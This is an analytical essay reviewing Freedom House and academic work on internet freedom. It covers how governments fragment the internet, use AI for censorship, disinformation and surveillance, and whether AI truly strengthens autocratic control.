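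The Platform Accountability and Consumer Transparency Act, a bill then before the US Congress, also required companies to explain removals and to take down illegal content by a deadline, in this case four days. The crucial difference is that a court had to find the content illegal first. Shahbaz and Funk were fairly positive about the bill.

So the test does separate the two laws, on grounds that a reader can check in their text. It is less clear how much the authors' verdicts depend on a law's text and how much on who governs. They say that a well-drafted law may work in a robust democracy while illiberal politicians abuse a similar one elsewhere. That seems right to me, but it also lets a government complain that Freedom House is judging its politics and not its law. The authors partly answer this complaint by criticising democracies too. For example, they objected that Australia's Online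 Safety Act let a commissioner order content removed within 24 hours under unclear definitions.

### A divided internet

Shahbaz, Funk and Vesteinsson (2022) made these concerns central to *Countering an Authoritarian Overhaul of the Internet*, arguing that governments were breaking the global internet into national pieces that were easier to control. Authorities in 47 of 70 countries limited access to foreign information sources. At least 23 countries proposed or passed laws restricting where personal data could go, and at least seven tried to centralise control of their networks and isolate them from the global internet.

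In Russia, blocking and domestic alternatives work together. After invading Ukraine in February 2022, the government blocked Facebook, Instagram and Twitter, which drove users to VK and Odnoklassniki, both run by a company that Kremlin allies partly own. Once most people have moved to a domestic platform, a government loses less support at home when it blocks foreign ones.

Physical isolation was the rarest of the three because it is expensive and technically difficult, and it can slow connections. Seven countries were attempting it, and Freedom House rated all of them Not Free in *Freedom in the World*. Laws on data were much harder to sort because both democracies and dictatorships made them, and some had good aims.

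The authors called some of these laws "data washing". A government passes a privacy law that resembles the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, and limits what companies may do with personal data. But the law also requires local storage, exempts the state, or gives more power to a politicised regulator. The United Arab Emirates modelled its law on the GDPR but exempted government entities that process personal data. Rwanda, where the authorities had already placed agents inside telecommunications companies, required companies to store data in the country unless the cybersecurity regulator allowed otherwise.

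The distinction between data washing and data protection is hard to apply to the GDPR. The GDPR allows transfers of personal data only to places with sufficient protection, so it also creates a barrier. And as Shahbaz pointed out in 2018, it doesn't apply to national security, so it does little to limit data collection by governments. The 2022 essay objects to such exemptions when they come "without safeguards". The difference must therefore lie largely in the courts and other laws around the GDPR, and a reader can't tell the two apart from the privacy law alone.

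The authors criticised the European Union's order to block the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik, because it covered all of their content, had no clear end date and lacked adequate oversight. They also examined countries that had signed the US-led Declaration for the Future of the Internet, a promise to keep the internet open. Internet freedom had declined over the past year in ten of the 18 signatories in the index, compared with 28 of all 70 countries. Eighteen countries are too few to show that signatories were doing worse than others, but the declines show that signing did not guarantee good conduct.

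Shahbaz and colleagues doubted that outsiders could stop the governments of China, Russia or Iran from isolating their people. They placed more hope in "swing states" such as Brazil, Nigeria and India, which had both protected and restricted rights online and could influence their regions. They argued that democracies should persuade such countries that an open internet was in their interest, write better laws of their own and invest more in civil society. Some evidence suggested that campaigning worked. Fewer countries shut down the internet that year, which Shahbaz and colleagues credited partly to broad coalitions against shutdowns, and a record 26 countries improved their scores.

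## AI as a tool of repression

Funk, Shahbaz and Vesteinsson, who also wrote the 2022 essay, argued in *The Repressive Power of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that AI was making censorship, surveillance and disinformation "easier, faster, cheaper, and more effective". They covered 70 countries from June 2022 to May 2023, the period in which ChatGPT appeared. They saw AI as an amplifier of methods that governments already used, and they didn't want the debate about existential risks from future AI to overshadow the harm that existing systems were doing.

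### Cheaper deception

In at least 47 of the 70 countries, progovernment commentators used covert or deceitful tactics to manipulate online discussion, twice as many as a decade earlier. Funk and colleagues expected these networks of commentators to adopt generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request). The networks could already spread material, and AI would make it cheaper to produce. In at least 16 countries, people had used such tools to distort information on political or social issues.

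In early 2023, Venezuelan state media shared videos from an international news channel that didn't exist. Its AI-generated presenters praised the Venezuelan economy. Freedom House first wrote that the company Synthesia had produced the videos, but corrected this in November 2023 to say that clients had made them with Synthesia's online tool. Synthesia said this violated its terms. The difference matters for regulation because a company can turn down a commission more easily than it can check every customer's script.

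The count of 16 countries is weak evidence of state repression, since the essay's examples include politicians out of power. In Pakistan, former prime minister Imran Khan shared an AI-generated video of a woman facing riot police. In the United States, accounts affiliated with the Trump and DeSantis campaigns used AI-generated content against each other. But Funk and colleagues thought 16 was probably an undercount, because fact-checkers often can't tell whether content is AI-generated.

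Fakes also help people deny the truth, an effect known as the "liar's dividend". In April 2023 Palanivel Thiagarajan, a prominent official in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, claimed that leaked recordings of him disparaging colleagues were machine-generated. Independent researchers found that at least one was authentic.

### Censorship by platforms and chatbots

In at least 22 countries (21 in the essay's online summary), laws required or pushed social media companies to moderate content automatically. Some laws do this indirectly, by setting a deadline that only software can meet. Vietnam gives platforms one day after notice to remove "toxic" content, and has since explicitly told them to use AI.

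In India, for example, the authorities ordered YouTube and Twitter in early 2023 to restrict a BBC documentary about communal violence that took place in Gujarat when Narendra Modi, now prime minister, led the state. Under India's rules for large platforms, the companies then had to use automated tools to find other posts sharing the film. A single order could therefore remove any number of copies without officials having to find them. Users see only that a private company has removed a post, which Funk and colleagues thought might make censorship less risky for rulers who fear public anger.

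The figure of 22 counts legal duties, so it doesn't measure how much speech platforms removed. Nigeria introduced a 48-hour removal deadline in 2022, but Funk and colleagues could not tell how far the government had enforced it since a new president took office. They also accepted that platforms need automated moderation for material such as child abuse imagery, which traumatises human moderators.

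Government control of chatbots was only just beginning in 2023. A chatbot trained on the global internet can tell people what their government has censored. In February 2023 Chinese regulators ordered Tencent and Ant Group to keep ChatGPT off their services, and Apple removed more than 100 similar apps from its Chinese store. In June China's internet regulator cleared 41 suppliers of generative AI, on condition that their products followed "core socialist values".

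Freedom House notes in *Advances In AI are Compounding Internet Freedom's Decline* that Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, refused to answer questions about Tiananmen Square. A refusal at least shows users that a subject is off limits. Chinese chatbots also repeated the Communist Party's claims about Taiwan, which users could easily mistake for neutral information.

Surveillance gets the least attention in the essay, with no chapter or country count of its own. Funk and colleagues describe systems that search social media for dissent and use facial scans to identify protesters. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) gives the example of Nikolay Glukhin, a Russian activist whom the Moscow subway's surveillance system identified after he held a solo demonstration in 2019. He took his case to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in 2023 that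 mass facial recognition without strict legal safeguards violates privacy, but by then Russia no longer recognised the court.

Older methods still accounted for much of the repression. Governments in a record 41 countries blocked websites with political, social or religious content. Iran had the year's largest decline in internet freedom. Protests there overwhelmed even its technically advanced censorship system, so the authorities cut off the internet.

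### The lesson from self-regulation

Funk and colleagues based their proposals for AI on the previous decade of internet policy. Governments had relied too heavily on platforms to regulate themselves, so users' protection depended on how much the companies chose to spend on it. After Elon Musk bought Twitter (now X) in October 2022, the company dismissed experts on human rights and safety. It also stopped reporting to Lumen, a database that publishes government orders to remove content. Meta, Google and Microsoft laid off staff who worked on subjects such as elections, AI ethics and content moderation.

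The authors saw the same risk in the voluntary safety commitments that the White House obtained in July 2023 from seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They called self-regulation a starting point and wanted Congress to pass binding laws.

In recommendations published with the essay, Freedom House asked governments to require independent audits and assessments of AI's effects on human rights. It said people should be able to have a human review an automated decision, and to appeal. It also wanted the European Union's AI Act, then still under negotiation, to ban facial recognition and "predictive policing", and companies to label AI-generated content. The stricter rules it sought would apply to two of its own donors, Amazon and Google, which helped pay for this edition.

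The essay's chapter on censorship shows that regulation can also be dangerous. India and Vietnam both regulated platforms, and their rules made censorship more efficient. Funk and colleagues respond that AI laws need human rights standards and that civil society should have a leading role in writing them. That is a reasonable answer in a country whose courts can restrain the government, but it offers little to people in Vietnam.

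### AI and immigration enforcement

In 2025, Shahbaz wrote about surveillance again, this time in democracies. His article first appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and Freedom House reprinted it as *Trump's Immigration Crackdown Is Built on AI Surveillance and Disregard for Due Process*. Freedom House credits the article to him in a newsletter.

He begins with "Catch and Revoke", a State Department programme that uses AI to scan social media and revoke the visas of foreigners who "appear to support" Hamas or other designated terrorist groups. He also discusses Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that allegedly built its database by collecting images of faces from the internet. Its clients have included the FBI and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE).

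Another company, Gravy Analytics, traded location data. Hacked files suggested that advertising firms had tracked people through thousands of apps, including ones for dating, prayer and pregnancy. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission barred the company from selling such data except in limited cases involving national security or law enforcement, the uses that concerned Shahbaz most.

Shahbaz's argument about due process starts from the fact that police can generally monitor public social media posts without the legal authorisation they usually need for a wiretap. Software can misread a post or identify the wrong person, and the person affected needs a chance to correct the mistake. If the government acts first and explains little, the mistake may stand. Without a hearing, the government could even deport a citizen under laws meant for foreigners.

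In about three months, the government abruptly changed or revoked the immigration status of more than 1,500 students, often with little explanation. It restored many students' status after court challenges.

Shahbaz accepts that governments must secure their borders and that people's rights vary with their legal status. He asks for oversight to prevent abuse and error, and redress for people wrongly accused. These requests are much less specific than the 2023 recommendations, and he doesn't call for a ban on any of the systems.

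The article shows a weaker link between AI and these harms than its headline suggests. Shahbaz doesn't show that software selected the 1,500 students. He also discusses the deportation of alleged Venezuelan gang members to a prison in El Salvador under a 1798 law, which didn't require AI. His case for hearings still holds, because people need a way to challenge mistakes whether an official or a machine makes them.

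Later contracts strengthen the concern about AI. According to Brookings' *How tech powers immigration enforcement*, the data company Palantir received $30 million to build "ImmigrationOS", a system to help choose people for arrest and manage their removal. The legal publication Lawfare reports that ICE planned to have nearly 30 contractors monitor social media around the clock, and that it obtained access to a platform that can analyse more than eight billion posts a day. The contractors could read only a small fraction of those posts, so software would largely determine whom they looked at.

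### AI in the 2025 and 2026 editions

In *Freedom on the Net 2025*, Vesteinsson and Baker list AI-generated content among the common methods of online manipulation, alongside paid commenters and websites that imitate trusted news outlets. They also anticipate a surge in government investment in AI, as Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian press freedom group, noted in its summary.

In the 2026 edition, Vesteinsson examined what happens when governments regulate AI. Many had chosen narrow laws against particular harms. He welcomed some, such as Britain's extension of its law on nonconsensual sexual imagery to AI tools, but found that others had given officials new ways to suppress speech.

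India's rules of February 2026 require prominent labels on AI-generated content, the kind of labelling Freedom House had recommended in 2023. But they also give platforms only three hours, down from 36, to remove material the authorities flag. Platforms can't assess a complaint carefully in three hours, so they have a strong reason to delete whatever the government flags.

The Mexican state of San Luis Potosí banned unauthorised AI imitations of people and the intentional spread of AI-generated disinformation. In May 2026 the authorities used the law to detain two online journalists, despite its exception for journalism. They had apparently reported on a video in which a gang accused the governor of corruption, and the governor said the video was AI-generated. The liar's dividend is much more dangerous when a politician can call a video fake and have the people reporting on it arrested.

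Vesteinsson also expects AI agents, which carry out tasks independently, to transform the internet, but he raises this as a question for future policy rather than a finding about repression.

### How much does AI help autocrats?

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that AI does not give rulers reliable control. A system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold for raising an alarm. If the threshold is low, the state punishes many innocent people and may provoke a backlash, while a high threshold lets real opponents escape. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "calibration dilemma" and argue that better AI cannot remove it.

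Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a system that scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats. If it judges 99% of each group correctly, it will catch about ten threats and wrongly flag about 10,000 innocent people. Only about one in 1,000 of the people it flags will be a threat. But the result depends heavily on accuracy. At 99.99%, there would be about 100 false alarms, few enough for the police to check by hand. Anastasopoulos and Lian give two better reasons to doubt that progress in AI will solve the problem. People change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for, and local officials distort the data to please their superiors.

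Their main example is China's pandemic "Health Code", which gave people a green, yellow or red status that could determine whether they could travel. In 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. The officials knew whom they wanted to stop and the system helped them do it, so this was not an error of prediction. Anger at such controls grew into nationwide demonstrations that November, and Beijing abruptly relaxed its restrictions in December. The protests can't fully explain that decision, because Beijing was also under economic strain.

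Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI helps autocrats identify known individuals, filter predictable content and sort leads for human review. This is consistent with much of the 2023 essay, including its account of platforms in India searching for copies of a known film. But Funk and colleagues thought more precise, less visible censorship would reduce public backlash, while Anastasopoulos and Lian think automated control can increase it. Both could be right, because people can easily miss a deleted post but will notice a red code that keeps them at home.

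Freedom House objected that AI surveillance treats everyone as a possible wrongdoer, and Anastasopoulos and Lian add that this can also weaken the state. But false alarms threaten a ruler only if people are able to act on their anger, so some states can withstand them. In Xinjiang, Shahbaz wrote in 2025, a person whose behaviour an algorithm flags can spend years in a reeducation camp without a fair trial.

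Internal police records would be the best evidence on this point because they could show how many people a system flagged, how many of them the police punished, and whether protests then grew or shrank compared with similar places that didn't use the system. Freedom House's country counts can't settle it because they don't measure how well a practice works.

Steve Feldstein and Shreya Joshi's *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026) is closer to the 2023 essay. They also say that AI makes repression faster, more efficient and larger in scale, and they add that falling costs are putting it within reach of poorer governments. The two works are not entirely independent, since Funk and colleagues listed Feldstein among the experts who had influenced their essay. Feldstein and Joshi report that the average score on a measure of digital repression rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025, and call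 AI a big factor. But the measure also covers internet shutdowns and other methods that don't require AI, so the rise alone can't show how much AI contributed.

Feldstein and Joshi also argue that the same technologies help people organise and expose corruption. This qualifies the 2023 essay only slightly, because Funk and colleagues already thought AI could help people evade censorship and document abuses. They disagree more sharply about information. Feldstein and Joshi believe autocrats now find it far harder to hide corruption, whereas Funk and colleagues feared that fakes would make true evidence easier to dismiss.

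Feldstein and Joshi's examples don't settle this. In Nepal and Bangladesh, young protesters used smartphones and social media to help force out their leaders, but that is evidence for digital technology in general, not for AI. A better test would be to follow genuine leaks about corruption in countries where AI fakes are common, and measure whether the public believed them and whether the officials involved lost their jobs.
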